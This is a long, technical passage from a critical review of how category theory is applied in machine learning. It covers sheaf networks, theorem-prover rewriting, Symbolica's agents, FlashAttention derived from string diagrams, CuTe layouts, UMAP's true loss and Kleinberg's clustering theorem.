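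Another problem is that a theory of all architectures also covers bad ones. Once engineers have picked an algebra, they can work out the constraint on the weights, but they still have to know which algebra suits the data. Suppose a network must compute profit from price and cost. If an engineer wrongly requires the output to stay the same when the inputs are swapped, a linear network can only return multiples of price plus cost, and no amount of training will fix it. Gavranović and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on choosing the right category, just as geometric deep learning depends on choosing the right group.

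### Sheaf networks and their re-test

Sheaf neural networks offer better evidence, because researchers have tested them against other models. In an ordinary graph neural network, each node holds a vector and repeatedly mixes it with its neighbours' vectors. This suits graphs where neighbouring nodes are alike. On heterophilic graphs, where neighbours tend to belong to different classes, mixing makes it harder for the network to tell the classes apart.

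A sheaf network gives each end of each edge its own matrix, which translates the node's vector into a space that belongs to the edge. If $F_i$ and $F_j$ are the matrices at the two ends of an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, the edge contributes

$$F_i^T (F_i x_i - F_j x_j)$$

to the correction at node $i$, and each round of mixing subtracts a multiple of the total. Suppose two connected nodes hold the numbers 3 and 1. Ordinary mixing has $F_i = F_j = 1$ and takes both nodes to 2. With $F_i = 1$ and $F_j = -1$, the correction vanishes when one value is the negative of the other, and mixing takes the nodes to 1 and −1. They settle on different values even though they are neighbours. The network learns the matrices from data.

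The connection with category theory is real but minor. A graph becomes a category if its nodes and edges are treated as objects, with an arrow from each node to each edge that touches it. A sheaf of this kind is then a functor from that category to vector spaces. However, no two of these arrows can be composed, so the requirement that a functor preserve composition adds no real constraint. An engineer could define the same network without category theory by specifying a matrix for each end of each edge.

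Sheaf models appear to bring real gains on heterophilic graphs. In the synthetic tests of *Polynomial Neural Sheaf Diffusion* (2025), a standard graph network got worse as neighbours became less alike, until it did little better than a network that ignores the edges, while sheaf models held up better. *Deep Neural Sheaf Diffusion* (2026) covers nine real graphs, including one in which 95% of edges join nodes of different classes. Its deeper sheaf networks with diagonal matrices consistently beat both an earlier sheaf model and standard graph networks on the heterophilic graphs. In both papers, however, the researchers were testing a sheaf model of their own.

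Most earlier tests also used a single fixed graph for training and testing. In *Benchmarking Sheaf Neural Networks for Inductive Tasks*, Fiorini, Coppola and Liò (2026) tested the harder and more common case in which the network must handle graphs, or parts of graphs, it has never seen. They took a standard training pipeline, replaced only the layer that passes messages between nodes, and completed 1,890 screening runs on 14 datasets before training the best configurations in full. The sheaf networks did not reach the strongest published baseline on any dataset. On ZINC, a set of molecules, their lowest error was 0.088, against 0.057 for the best rival. On CIFAR10 images converted to graphs, their best accuracy was 67.5%, against 77.2%. They came closest on four datasets, where they trailed the best method by 1.4% on average, but the rival methods also differed least from one another on those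 four.

The evidence also counts against the usual explanation for why sheaves help. If it were right, longer vectors at each node should help most when information has to travel far across the graph, but Fiorini and colleagues found that they helped about as much on tasks designed to need long-range information as on other tasks. This suggests that longer vectors simply make the network bigger. Unconstrained matrices did better than orthogonal ones, which preserve lengths and so carry more geometric structure. Standard components around the sheaf layer, such as residual connections, explained 26.7% of the variation in scores, compared with 21.1% for all sheaf-specific choices combined.

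These findings don't refute the results on heterophilic graphs, which the re-test didn't repeat, but they do mean the measured advantage is confined to those graphs. Sheaf networks remain a tool under active development. *Sheaf-MPNN* (2026) is an open-source library that lets users of PyTorch Geometric, a common package for graph networks, build sheaf networks from local steps without assembling one very large matrix.

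### An approximation theorem

Building a constraint into a network might stop it from computing a function the user needs. By the universal approximation theorem, an ordinary network with one wide enough hidden layer can approximate any continuous function. Mašulović (2026) proves a version of this theorem for equivariant maps between coalgebras in *Coalgebras for categorical deep learning*.

The theorem requires fairly strict conditions. Inputs and outputs lie in finite-dimensional spaces $V$ and $W$. A functor $E$ describes the kind of behaviour to preserve. It must act linearly and continuously on continuous maps, and it has a natural transformation $\delta$ from $E$ to $E$ applied twice. The structure maps $\alpha : V \to E(V)$ and $\beta : W \to E(W)$ must be linear, $\alpha$ must be compatible with $\delta$, and $\beta$ must have a linear left inverse $\gamma$ that is also compatible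 with $\delta$. Under these conditions, for any continuous equivariant map, any error tolerance, and any closed and bounded set of inputs that is itself a coalgebra, some network with one hidden layer of vector-valued neurons is *exactly* equivariant and approximates the map within the tolerance on that set.

The proof starts with an ordinary network $f$ that approximates the target and replaces it with $\alpha ; E(f) ; \gamma$. For a finite group, this averages $f$ over all the group's transformations. For the swap, it averages a matrix with the version that has both its rows and its columns swapped:

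$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\right] = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The result has the required form, but Mašulović works out only one case of the theorem, averaging over a finite group, and Yarotsky had already published that method without coalgebras. The example doesn't extend to rotations in three dimensions, because there are infinitely many of them and $E(V)$ would have infinite dimension. The paper's result counts as a theorem in the report's sense, but the paper lacks an example that needs the extra generality. Like the classical result, the theorem gives no way to find the weights by training.

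### What "logically verifiable" guarantees

Nye (2025), in *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures*, pursues the hope of building logic into networks. The method turns a logical theory into a category whose morphisms are the theory's operations, and then maps that category into Para. For ordinary true-or-false logic, with 1 for true and 0 for false, the resulting operations are

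$$x \text{ and } y = \sigma(\beta(x + y - 1.5)) \qquad x \text{ or } y = \sigma(\beta(x + y - 0.5)) \qquad \text{not } x = \sigma(\beta(1 - 2x))$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is an adjustable number that makes the rise steeper. Nye claims this makes logical violations "mathematically impossible".

The theorems apply only to inputs that are exactly 0 or 1, and the outputs become exact only as $\beta$ goes to infinity. For finite $\beta$, a single "and" can be wrong by up to $1/(1 + e^{0.5\beta})$. "True and true" comes out as 0.993 when $\beta = 10$, which is close enough for most purposes, but as 0.73 when $\beta = 2$.

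Inputs between 0 and 1 are a more serious problem. By De Morgan's law, "not ($x$ and $y$)" should equal "(not $x$) or (not $y$)". If both inputs are 0.6 and $\beta = 20$, the first expression comes to almost exactly 1 and the second to almost exactly 0. Raising $\beta$, which is supposed to make the logic stricter, makes this disagreement worse. A vision or language model would supply inputs like 0.6, and Nye leaves the connection to such models for future work. These networks also can't compute anything outside the chosen logic. Nye considers this an advantage for specialised reasoning, but no experiment in the main text tests it.

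### Rewriting the question for a theorem prover

Categories have a more practical use in automated proof. In Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, a proof is a sequence of commands called tactics that transform a statement until nothing remains to prove. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) defines a "rewriting category" whose objects are statements and whose arrows are sequences of tactics. Groups don't fit because tactics can lose information and so can't always be reversed. For instance, one can weaken $x > 1$ to $x > 0$ but can't go back. Two statements are equivalent if arrows run both ways between them, and an ideal prover would solve equivalent statements equally often.

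Existing provers based on language models don't solve equivalent statements of a problem equally well. Olejniczak and colleagues took 488 standard problems and produced 5 to 15 equivalent versions of each, about 5,700 statements in all. They gave DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B eight attempts per problem. On the validation half, it solved 78.4% of the original statements but only 71.1% when given a random equivalent version of each. On the test half, the rate fell from 61.7% to 59.7%.

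Their remedy is to split a fixed number of attempts between the original statement and seven rewritings. Adding the rewriting tactics to the start of a rewriting's proof turns it into a proof of the original. With 64 attempts, this raised DeepSeek-Prover's success rate on a set of deliberately transformed inequalities from 37.3% to 45.5%. On the untransformed inequalities, the rate fell from 66.7% to 64.7%. The method was slightly worse than using the original statement for Goedel-Prover-SFT at every budget on the 488 problems, and gave mixed results for Goedel-Prover-DPO. The main tests covered only provers that don't reason at length before answering, so they don't show how much stronger systems would gain.

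The tool's effect has been measured, and the category clearly defines what the prover should be insensitive to, but it isn't clear that the tool needed the category. Equivalence requires only that an arrow exist in each direction, and trying several versions of an input is an established technique in machine learning. EvolProver, which trains on rewritten problems instead, keeps 65.2% of its success when the inequalities are transformed, about the same as the 64.4% for DeepSeek-Prover with rewriting, both with 32 attempts.

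### Symbolica's promise and its products

The largest commercial investment in these ideas is Symbolica, which George Morgan, a former Tesla engineer, founded in 2022. (It is unrelated to the computer algebra system of the same name.) Gavranović and Lessard worked there when they wrote the position paper with researchers from Google DeepMind. Goldman (2024), in *Vinod Khosla is betting on a former Tesla autopilot engineer who quit*, reported that Symbolica had raised $33 million in a round led by Khosla's venture firm. Khosla admitted he did not understand the paper, but took the interest of very capable people as a sign that the idea mattered. Morgan promised "an entire class of models that outperform the transformer", the architecture behind today's large language models.

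Baez was more cautious that month in a forum thread, Kimmey's *Discussion* (2024). He called the paper "a sketch of a plan" and expected commercial results to take at least a year or two. In the thread *Any thoughts on Symbolica?*, someone at the company replied that category theory was not a "singular whim" but part of a serious research programme.

According to Baez (2025), in *Category Theorists in AI*, Morgan soon fired some of the programme's category theorists after continuing disagreements, and another resigned. In his account, Morgan had begun with a different approach based on hypergraphs and was never fully convinced by category theory. The account is second-hand, and Baez says non-disclosure agreements keep those involved from discussing it. It also differs from Goldman's article, in which Khosla's first $2 million was already meant to test category theory.

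Symbolica's main product since then has been Agentica, a framework for building agents on top of other companies' language models. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) describes a 350-line Python agent for ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few example grids. The language model works in a Python session that stays open. It writes a program for the rule, runs it on the examples and revises it, and it can start further agents to explore other ideas. Symbolica ran these tests itself on the public puzzles:

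| Model | Score alone | Score with Agentica | Cost per task alone | Cost per task with Agentica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.03% | 85.28% | $3.81 | $6.94 |
| GPT 5.2 | 59.81% (on 107 of the 120 puzzles) | 70.27% | $2.05 | $5.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.15% | 49.58% | $1.37 | $10.40 |

For Opus 4.6, scoring 6.25 percentage points higher cost 82% more per task. The later *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a much larger gain on a benchmark of interactive games, from 0.25% for $8,900 with Opus 4.6 alone to 36.08% for $1,005. Symbolica labels its score unverified and gives no figure for a competing agent framework.

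These results are useful, but nothing in them points to category theory. Symbolica doesn't mention it in the ARC-AGI-2 post, and credits "recursive language models", which can call further copies of themselves, and agents that act by writing code. Symbolica cites another team that scored 68.33% with GPT 5.2 and a purpose-built Python session, close to Agentica's 70.27%. Categorical thinking may have shaped the project without being visible in the finished work, as Cook says can happen, but there is little for it to explain, because the other team got nearly the same score with a similar Python setup.

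Symbolica still makes the claim. Its undated home page, *Intelligence, Redefined*, describes Agentica as drawing on "types and composition, two of the fundamental building blocks of category theory", but Python programmers use both without studying category theory. The company's *Neural + Symbolic*, also undated, describes research on a "proprietary non-LLM categorical architecture" for writing programs. Such an architecture would be much closer to what Morgan promised in 2024, but the scores Symbolica published in February and March 2026 all came from agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's language models, which are transformers.

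## Deriving GPU code from diagrams

An architecture determines which function a network computes but not how a chip should compute it, and two programs for the same function can differ several-fold in speed. A short program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU) is called a kernel. The best-known recent example is FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues released in 2022 and which computes attention, the central operation of a transformer, up to six times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code. They derived it by hand, without category theory, and needed three versions over three years to catch up with the hardware. Abbott and Zardini (2024), in *FlashAttention on a Napkin*, argue that string diagrams could make such derivations routine.

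### Why moving data is the bottleneck

A GPU has a large main memory and many processors, each with a small, fast memory on the chip. Numbers must move from main memory to the chip before a processor can use them. Abbott and Zardini report that Nvidia's H100 can perform 591 operations in the time it takes to fetch one 16-bit number. They cite an estimate that computing power triples every two years while memory bandwidth grows only 1.6-fold, so the gap is widening. A kernel that does little with each number it fetches leaves the processors idle, waiting for data.

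In attention, every token of text has three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The network compares each query with every key to get a score. Softmax turns each query's scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. For 41,472 tokens, the table of scores has 1.7 billion entries. If each query has 128 numbers, that is 324 times as many numbers as all the queries contain. A simple program writes this table to main memory, reads it back to apply softmax, writes the weights out and reads them back to average the values. Doing all three steps on the chip, which programmers call fusing them, would be much better, but the table is far too big to fit.

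### What the notation leaves out

To split up the work, a programmer has to know which parts of it are independent, and the usual formula for attention, $\text{softmax}(QK^T)V$, doesn't show this. $QK^T$ is a table with a row for each query and a column for each key, and softmax could run along either the rows or the columns. For a table with rows (1, 3) and (2, 2), softmax along the rows gives (0.12, 0.88) and (0.5, 0.5), while softmax down the columns gives (0.27, 0.73) and (0.73, 0.27). Attention applies softmax along the rows, so each query's row is independent of the others. Different processors can therefore take different queries, but no processor can finish a row without information about all the keys.

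Vincent Abbott's neural circuit diagrams are string diagrams that show which axis of an array each operation acts on. Each axis has a wire labelled with its size, and a dashed line separates one array from the next. When softmax acts on one axis of a two-axis array, its symbol sits on the wire for that axis, and the wire for the other axis passes over it. Abbott and Zardini call this "weaving" the operation over the other axis, meaning that the network repeats the operation independently at every position along that axis.

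### Softmax in pieces

Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Programs first subtract the largest score from every score, which doesn't change the answer but prevents overflow (in 16-bit arithmetic, $e^{12}$ is too large to store). Both the maximum and the total depend on the whole row. A program also can't apply softmax to each block of a row and combine the results, because the softmax of a single score is always 1.

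So softmax isn't compositional, but as with elapsed time in the weather program, keeping more information fixes this. For each block, the program keeps the maximum $m$ and the sum $z$ of the exponentials after subtracting $m$. Two blocks merge by the rule

$$(m_1, z_1),\,(m_2, z_2) \;\mapsto\; \big(m,\; e^{m_1 - m} z_1 + e^{m_2 - m} z_2\big), \qquad m = \max(m_1, m_2)$$

Suppose one block has scores 1 and 3 and another has a score of 2. The first block has a maximum of 3 and a sum of $e^{-2} + 1 = 1.135$, and the second has a maximum of 2 and a sum of 1. The merged maximum is 3, and the merged sum is $1.135 + e^{-1} \times 1 = 1.503$. Calculating directly from all three scores gives the same sum, $e^{-2} + 1 + e^{-1} = 1.503$.

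The weighted average works the same way. If the values are 10, 20 and 30, the first block's running total is $10e^{-2} + 20 = 21.35$ and the second's is 30. Rescaling the second total by $e^{-1}$ and adding it to the first gives 32.39. Dividing by 1.503 at the end gives 21.55, the correct output.

This rule makes FlashAttention possible. A processor can read one block of keys and values, merge it into the running maximum, sum and total, discard the block and read the next. The scores never go to main memory, and the space needed on the chip doesn't grow with the length of the text. Milakov and Gimelshein had already published the running maximum and sum in 2018, also without using category theory.

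### From diagram to kernel

Abbott and Zardini's method starts with a diagram of attention in which colours show where each array is stored, black for main memory and orange for the chip. Every change of colour is a transfer, so the total size of the arrays that change colour is the amount of data moved.

The next step is to group an axis. If an operation is woven over an axis, a programmer can split the axis into groups and give each group to a different processor. In attention, this works for the query axis. The programmer marks the grouping on the diagram by replacing the label on the orange part of the query wire with the group size $g$.

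The next step is streaming, which feeds an axis to the chip in blocks. Streaming requires an accumulator, which is a rule for updating the result so far with the next block. The merging rule above provides one for softmax followed by a weighted sum. A "fusion theorem" extends this to all of attention by showing that a streamable operation stays streamable when a programmer attaches other operations or weaves it over further axes, as long as the streamed axis remains. Attaching the query–key comparison and weaving over the queries therefore gives FlashAttention's overall plan.

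The relabelled diagram also yields a performance model. For $n$ tokens with $d$ numbers per vector, the transfers to and from the chip come to

$$H = 2nd + \frac{2n^2 d}{g}$$

The first term counts reading the queries and writing the outputs. The second counts reading all the keys and values once per group, so larger groups move less data. With 41,472 tokens, $d = 128$ and groups of 384 queries, $H$ is about 1.2 billion numbers, a sixth of the 6.9 billion that the simple program moves. The chip's memory $M$ limits $g$ because it must hold a group's queries and outputs. Setting $g = M/(2d)$ turns the second term into $4n^2d^2/M$, so doubling the on-chip memory halves that term. For multiplying large matrices, the corresponding term falls only as $1/\sqrt{M}$.

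### Predictions for the H100

Abbott and Zardini use this model to predict that storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 can make attention up to four times as fast, because each number takes half as long to move and twice as many fit on the chip. They predict a 2.83-fold speedup for large matrix multiplications.

They then work out a version for a simplified H100. They assign the matrix multiplications to tensor cores (circuits that only multiply matrices), choose group sizes that the hardware can handle, and count the clock cycles of every step. The design uses 8-bit queries and keys. For each block, the tensor cores need six cycles per thread, and the exponentials in softmax need about four on a separate, slower unit that can run at the same time. They calculate that the ideal speed is 1.32 quadrillion operations per second and that, without caching, a processor must handle at least 295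 queries at once to avoid waiting for main memory.

Abbott and Zardini compared the model with published results for FlashAttention-3 and took no measurements of their own. FlashAttention-3, the 2024 version for this generation of chip, reaches 75% of the H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers and 60% with 8-bit ones. The model gives both percentages if softmax is assumed to take 66% longer than its cycle count implies. A single assumption fitting two results is mildly encouraging, but the 66% was not measured independently, and Abbott and Zardini acknowledge that the overhead of small blocks could explain the shortfall instead. They criticise deep learning for relying on intuitions formed after the fact, and the same criticism applies to their own explanation until someone tests it on a new kernel.

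The diagrams also can't yet express one of FlashAttention-3's main techniques, working on data while it is still spread across the tensor cores' registers. The derived algorithm has to send that data through the chip's shared memory and needs more storage. So the method explains the design of an old kernel but doesn't reproduce its best version. It is also unclear how much category theory contributes to the explanation, since Abbott and Zardini leave the categorical description of their diagrams out of the paper.

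### A new kernel for a new kind of attention

In *Accelerating Machine Learning Systems via Category Theory*, Abbott, Kamiya and colleagues (2025) used the method to develop a new replacement for softmax that avoids exponentials and can still stream. The cycle counts had suggested that exponentials were a bottleneck, since they take half as many cycles as the matrix multiplications with 16-bit numbers and just as many with 8-bit numbers.

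They prove that any weighting of the following form can stream:

$$\text{weight}_i = \frac{a_1(x_i)}{b\big(\sum_j a_2(x_j)\big)}$$

Here $a_1$, $a_2$ and $b$ are any fixed functions. The theorem holds because a program needs only two running totals, one for the weighted values and one for the denominator, and both sums can be split anywhere. Kernel programmers would want this theorem, though they could easily prove it without a diagram.

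Their choice, "spherical attention", divides each score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores. For scores of 1, 3 and 2, the squares sum to 14, so the weights are 0.27, 0.80 and 0.53. Unlike a softmax weight, each weight is negative when its score is negative. Abbott and colleagues propose using this to model gene networks, in which some genes suppress others.

They wrote the kernel by hand from the diagrams and timed it on an A100, the generation before the H100, with these results:

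| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Speed on long sequences | about 200 trillion operations per second, 64% of the chip's peak |
| Compared with PyTorch | up to 3.6 times as fast (PyTorch ran out of memory on the longest sequences) |
| Compared with FlashAttention-2 | within 5% at about 41,500 tokens |
| Accuracy | 99.7% of outputs within 0.01 of a 32-bit reference |

FlashAttention-2 is the more demanding baseline. Abbott and colleagues point out that it had much more tuning and that it moves data directly between threads, which their kernel doesn't do. But it also computes softmax attention, including the exponentials, so the new kernel came close to its speed while doing an easier job. They also chose sequence lengths that divide evenly among the A100's 108 processors. One important optimisation, padding the end of each row in shared memory, didn't come from the diagrams. The chip's shared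 memory is divided into 32 banks, and without the padding the kernel would have used only eight of them at a time, losing 75% of the throughput.

This comparison of a new kernel with strong alternatives is the best evidence in this area that the diagrams are a useful tool. But the inputs were random numbers, and Abbott and colleagues report no trained model. It therefore remains unknown whether a network with spherical attention learns as well as one with softmax or can identify real gene interactions.

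### From drawings to software

Up to this point, a person had to read the diagrams. *Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms* (Abbott and Zardini, 2026) defines a category that a computer can work with. Its objects include arrays, each treated as copies of a basic type, one for every position along the array's axes. Its morphisms include operations repeated across an axis and "reindexings", which copy or rearrange positions.

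The definition comes with rules for when a program may change the order of these steps. An ordinary function gives the same result whether copying comes before or after it. This isn't true of dropout, which randomly sets numbers to zero during training. If copying comes first, dropout can zero one copy of a number and keep the other, which can't happen if dropout comes first. Software that rearranges networks therefore can't treat the two orders as equivalent.

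The accompanying Python package, pyncd, lets a user build a network by composing operations. It matches their axes automatically, lists the sizes that the user has to choose, and converts the result into a PyTorch module. A companion TypeScript package, tsncd, draws the diagrams. Abbott and Zardini used pyncd to build an attention block with eight heads (parallel copies of attention), gave it the same weights as a handwritten PyTorch version, and got exactly equal outputs on a random batch. This is evidence that pyncd works correctly, but, like Cruttwell and colleagues' digit classifier, it doesn't show that the approach has an advantage.

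Their largest example is DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. Pyncd describes its architecture and tsncd draws it, from the overall stack of layers down to the "mixture of experts", in which a gate sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. The package doesn't run the model from this description. Abbott and Zardini say the simplified form of the expert layers used in the drawing isn't sufficient for direct computation, and they compile and check only the small attention block.

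The pyncd package does not derive kernels either. Abbott and Zardini call automatic derivation the most valuable feature they could add, but leave it to future work. A user can describe a network in the package, but has to do the grouping, streaming and cycle counting by hand. The only application of the method they cite is the spherical attention kernel, and both were on that team, so there is no evidence yet that outside engineers have adopted the method.

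Paul Wilson's catgrad compiler also represents networks as string diagrams. It generates a network's training code in advance, using the reverse derivatives that Wilson and Zanasi applied to Boolean circuits, so the finished program can run without a deep learning framework. That could make a network easier to deploy, but catgrad does not derive a faster way to compute attention or explain an existing one.

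### Nvidia's memory layouts

A kernel has to keep track of where each number is stored. Memory is a single sequence of addresses, so a program needs a rule, called a layout, that turns a position in a table into an address. Nvidia's CUTLASS library, which engineers use to write fast kernels, has a system of such rules called CuTe. In CuTe, the layout (4, 8):(1, 4) describes a table with 4 rows and 8 columns and sends row $i$, column $j$, counting from zero, to address $i + 4j$. The entry in row 2, column 3 is therefore at address 14.

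To multiply large matrices, kernels cut them into tiles. Cutting this table into 2 × 2 tiles gives the nested layout ((2, 2), (2, 4)):((1, 4), (2, 8)), in which the first pair of coordinates gives the position within a tile and the second selects the tile. The same entry is in row 0, column 1 of the tile at row 1, column 1 of the grid of tiles, and its address is still $0 \times 1 + 1 \times 4 + 1 \times 2 + 1 \times 8 = 14$. CUTLASS can derive the nested layout from simpler ones, but the operations are subtle, and it isn't always obvious which layouts a programmer can compose.

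*Categorical Foundations for CuTe Layouts* (Carlisle, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes these operations for "tractable" layouts, which satisfy a divisibility condition and include almost all layouts used in practice. The objects of its category are nested lists of positive integers, and the morphisms are small diagrams of arrows between the entries of two lists. Apart from some degenerate cases, each tractable layout corresponds to exactly one morphism in a standard form, and composing morphisms gives the composite layout. A programmer can therefore compose two layouts by translating them into diagrams, joining the diagrams and translating back. Carlisle and colleagues, who work at the company Colfax Research, implemented this in Python and tested that it agrees with CUTLASS.

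These are new theorems about a system that engineers already use heavily, including in FlashAttention. But Nvidia's engineers built CuTe before this account of it existed, so the popularity of CUTLASS doesn't show that engineers have adopted the category theory. Layouts can also be described without category theory. Triton, a rival system, describes its layouts with linear algebra over bits. These layouts require sizes that are powers of two, but can express some scrambled memory patterns that CuTe layouts generally can't. Other researchers have recently described both systems using relations between sets of integers.

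Carlisle and colleagues call their work "theoretical in nature" and don't report that it made any kernel faster. But one of them, Jay Shah, is also the first author of the FlashAttention-3 paper, so at least one expert kernel writer considered the categorical account worth developing.

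## Dimension reduction and clustering

UMAP, a program for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, began with category theory, unlike CuTe, which Nvidia's engineers built before anyone described it with categories. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018, *UMAP*) derived it from functors and say they developed it because of its mathematical foundations. In one of their test sets, which has 26,774 gene measurements for each of 20,921 mouse cells, UMAP draws each cell as a dot, with similar cells close together.

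*On UMAP's true loss function* (Damrich and Hamprecht, 2021) reported that UMAP had replaced t-SNE, the previous standard, in many disciplines. *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) still ranks it among the most powerful and flexible dimension reduction methods. People outside category theory have clearly adopted UMAP, but that doesn't tell us whether category theory is the reason it works. For clustering, the task of sorting data into groups, category theory does provide a theorem, but few practitioners use it.

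### The derivation of UMAP

The derivation starts by assuming that the data are spread evenly over a curved surface, or manifold, inside the high-dimensional space. Real data are denser in some places than in others, so McInnes and colleagues let the unit of distance vary, making it longer where points are sparse. Each point then has its own metric space, in which only distances from that point to its neighbours are finite. These spaces usually conflict, since two points can be one unit apart in the first point's space and three units apart in the second's.

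To merge the spaces, they first translate each one into a fuzzy simplicial set. A simplicial set is a shape built from points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts. Formally, it is a functor that gives the set of pieces of each dimension and records how they fit together. In the fuzzy version, every piece also has a membership strength between 0 and 1. The translation is also a functor, adapted from work by David Spivak. It gives an edge of length $d$ the strength $e^{-d}$.

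McInnes and colleagues then take the union of all these fuzzy sets. If an edge has strength $a$ in one point's space and $b$ in the other's, its strength in the union is $a + b - ab$, the probability that at least one of two independent events with probabilities $a$ and $b$ happens. They build a second fuzzy simplicial set from a candidate drawing, and look for the drawing whose set matches the first as closely as possible.

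### The algorithm as it runs

The program keeps only the points and edges, because triangles and larger pieces would take too much computation. What remains is a weighted graph. For each point $x_i$, the program finds the $k$ nearest neighbours (15 by default) and gives the edge to neighbour $x_j$ the weight

$$w_{i \to j} = e^{-(d(x_i, x_j) - \rho_i)/\sigma_i}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the distance to the nearest neighbour, and the program chooses $\sigma_i$ so that the $k$ weights add up to $\log_2 k$. With $k = 4$ and neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the weights are 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16, which add up to 2. Neighbours at 10, 20, 30 and 40 get the same four weights, as the assumption of even spread requires. McInnes and colleagues chose the target $\log_2 k$ by experiment rather than deriving it from the theory.

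The program then picks edges at random, in proportion to their weights, and pulls the two dots joined by each edge closer together. After each pull, it pushes one of the two away from other dots chosen at random (five by default). Calculating the repulsion between all pairs would be much slower, since the mouse data has about 219 million pairs. McInnes and colleagues took this sampling method from LargeVis, an earlier visualization program.

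### The loss UMAP actually minimises

Let $\mu$ be the weight of the edge between two points after the union, and $\nu$ the corresponding strength in the drawing, which is close to 1 for nearby dots and falls towards 0 with distance. Apart from a constant factor, the published loss for the pair is

$$-\mu \log \nu - (1 - \mu)\log(1 - \nu)$$

The first term attracts and the second repels. The loss is lowest when $\nu = \mu$, so a perfect drawing would reproduce every weight. Damrich and Hamprecht worked out the average effect of the sampling and found that the program minimises something else:

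$$-\mu \log \nu - r\log(1 - \nu), \qquad r = \frac{(d_i + d_j)\,m}{2n}$$

Here $d_i$ is the total weight of the edges at point $i$, $m$ is the number of random dots per pull, and $n$ is the number of points. The attraction is as published, but the repulsion is far weaker. For a dataset of cells from the worm *C. elegans*, the published repulsion weight $1 - \mu$ averages 0.9999, while $r$ is never above 0.0043. (Strictly, UMAP's updates don't minimise any loss. Damrich and Hamprecht also pushed the randomly chosen dots, which gives the formula above and hardly changes the drawings.)

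The effective loss is lowest at $\nu = \mu/(\mu + r)$. With $r = 0.0043$, the four weights in the example above have targets of 0.996, 0.992, 0.986 and 0.974. The program therefore pulls all four neighbours towards about the same small distance, which discards almost all the information in the weights except whether either point is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours.

Damrich and Hamprecht confirmed this with experiments. They gave UMAP 1,000 points from a ring that was already two-dimensional and started it from the correct drawing. UMAP squeezed the ring almost to a line. The published loss function gave a higher value for this result (70,235) than for a drawing with all the dots infinitely far apart (62,959). For the worm cells, they reversed the weights so that the furthest of the $k$ neighbours counted most, and the drawing was as good as before, if not better.

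### Does the derivation explain UMAP's success?

The theory behind UMAP mostly doesn't explain why its drawings are good. Reversing the weights did not damage the drawings, which suggests that the weights are not the reason for their quality. Following the theory more faithfully would not have improved the program either, since *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022) reports that minimising the published loss directly produces too much repulsion.

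Damrich and Hamprecht suggest instead that UMAP works because sampling keeps total attraction and total repulsion similar. Under the published loss, repulsion would dominate, because the number of neighbouring pairs grows in proportion to $n$ while the number of all pairs grows with $n^2$. They call this explanation tentative and don't explain why balance should help. If they are right, UMAP's success comes largely from a shortcut borrowed from LargeVis.

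The result depends on dataset size. With only 100 points and default settings, $r$ is about 0.2, so an edge of weight 0.16 has a target of about 0.45 and the weights matter. The theory may also have helped McInnes and colleagues arrive at their design, but they acknowledge that a class of earlier methods, including t-SNE, also uses neighbour graphs. The weights were the theory's more distinctive contribution, and on large datasets the program barely uses them.

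### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

McInnes and colleagues note that their choice of maps between metric spaces closely mirrors earlier work on clustering by Gunnar Carlsson and Facundo Mémoli, who were themselves responding to a negative result. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, Kleinberg (2002) considered methods that take the distances between points and return a single partition into clusters. He proposed three requirements:

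- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same positive number doesn't change the clusters.
- Richness: every partition is the answer for some set of distances.
- Consistency: shrinking distances within clusters and stretching distances between them doesn't change the clusters.

No method meets all three. With two points, any distance is a multiple of any other, so scale invariance forces the same answer every time and richness fails. For more points, suppose a method can sometimes group houses into countries and sometimes into cities. By consistency, it must return countries whenever they are compact enough and far enough apart, and the same goes for cities. Take a map on which the countries meet this condition and the cities are very compact, then enlarge it until the gaps between cities are wide enough. If the cities were compact enough to begin with, they still meet their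 own condition after the enlargement, so the method must now return cities. This violates scale invariance.

Single linkage can meet any two of the requirements, depending on the rule for when it stops. It starts with each point in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose closest members are nearest to each other. Kleinberg shows that stopping at a fixed distance violates scale invariance, stopping at a fixed number of clusters violates richness, and stopping at a fixed fraction of the largest distance violates consistency.

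### Clustering as a functor

*Persistent Clustering and a Theorem of J. Kleinberg* (Carlsson and Mémoli, 2008) changed both what a clustering method returns and what it must satisfy. A method returns a partition for every scale $r \geq 0$, and clusters can only merge as $r$ grows. The inputs form a category whose objects are finite metric spaces and whose morphisms are maps that never increase a distance. The method must be a functor on this category, so these maps must send any two points in the same cluster at scale $r$ to points that also share a cluster at scale $r$.

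Single linkage is provably the only clustering functor that meets three conditions: it partitions the original set of points, it merges the points of a two-point dataset exactly when the distance threshold $r$ reaches the distance between them, and it merges nothing while $r$ is below the smallest distance between points in the data.

The proof first shows that every single-linkage merge must occur. If two points are at most $r$ apart, there is a morphism onto them from a pair exactly $r$ apart. That pair forms one cluster at scale $r$, so the two points must share a cluster too, and so must any points joined by a chain of such steps. To rule out other merges, the proof then shrinks each single-linkage cluster to a point. The remaining distances are all greater than $r$, so nothing merges, and the original clusters must have been separate.

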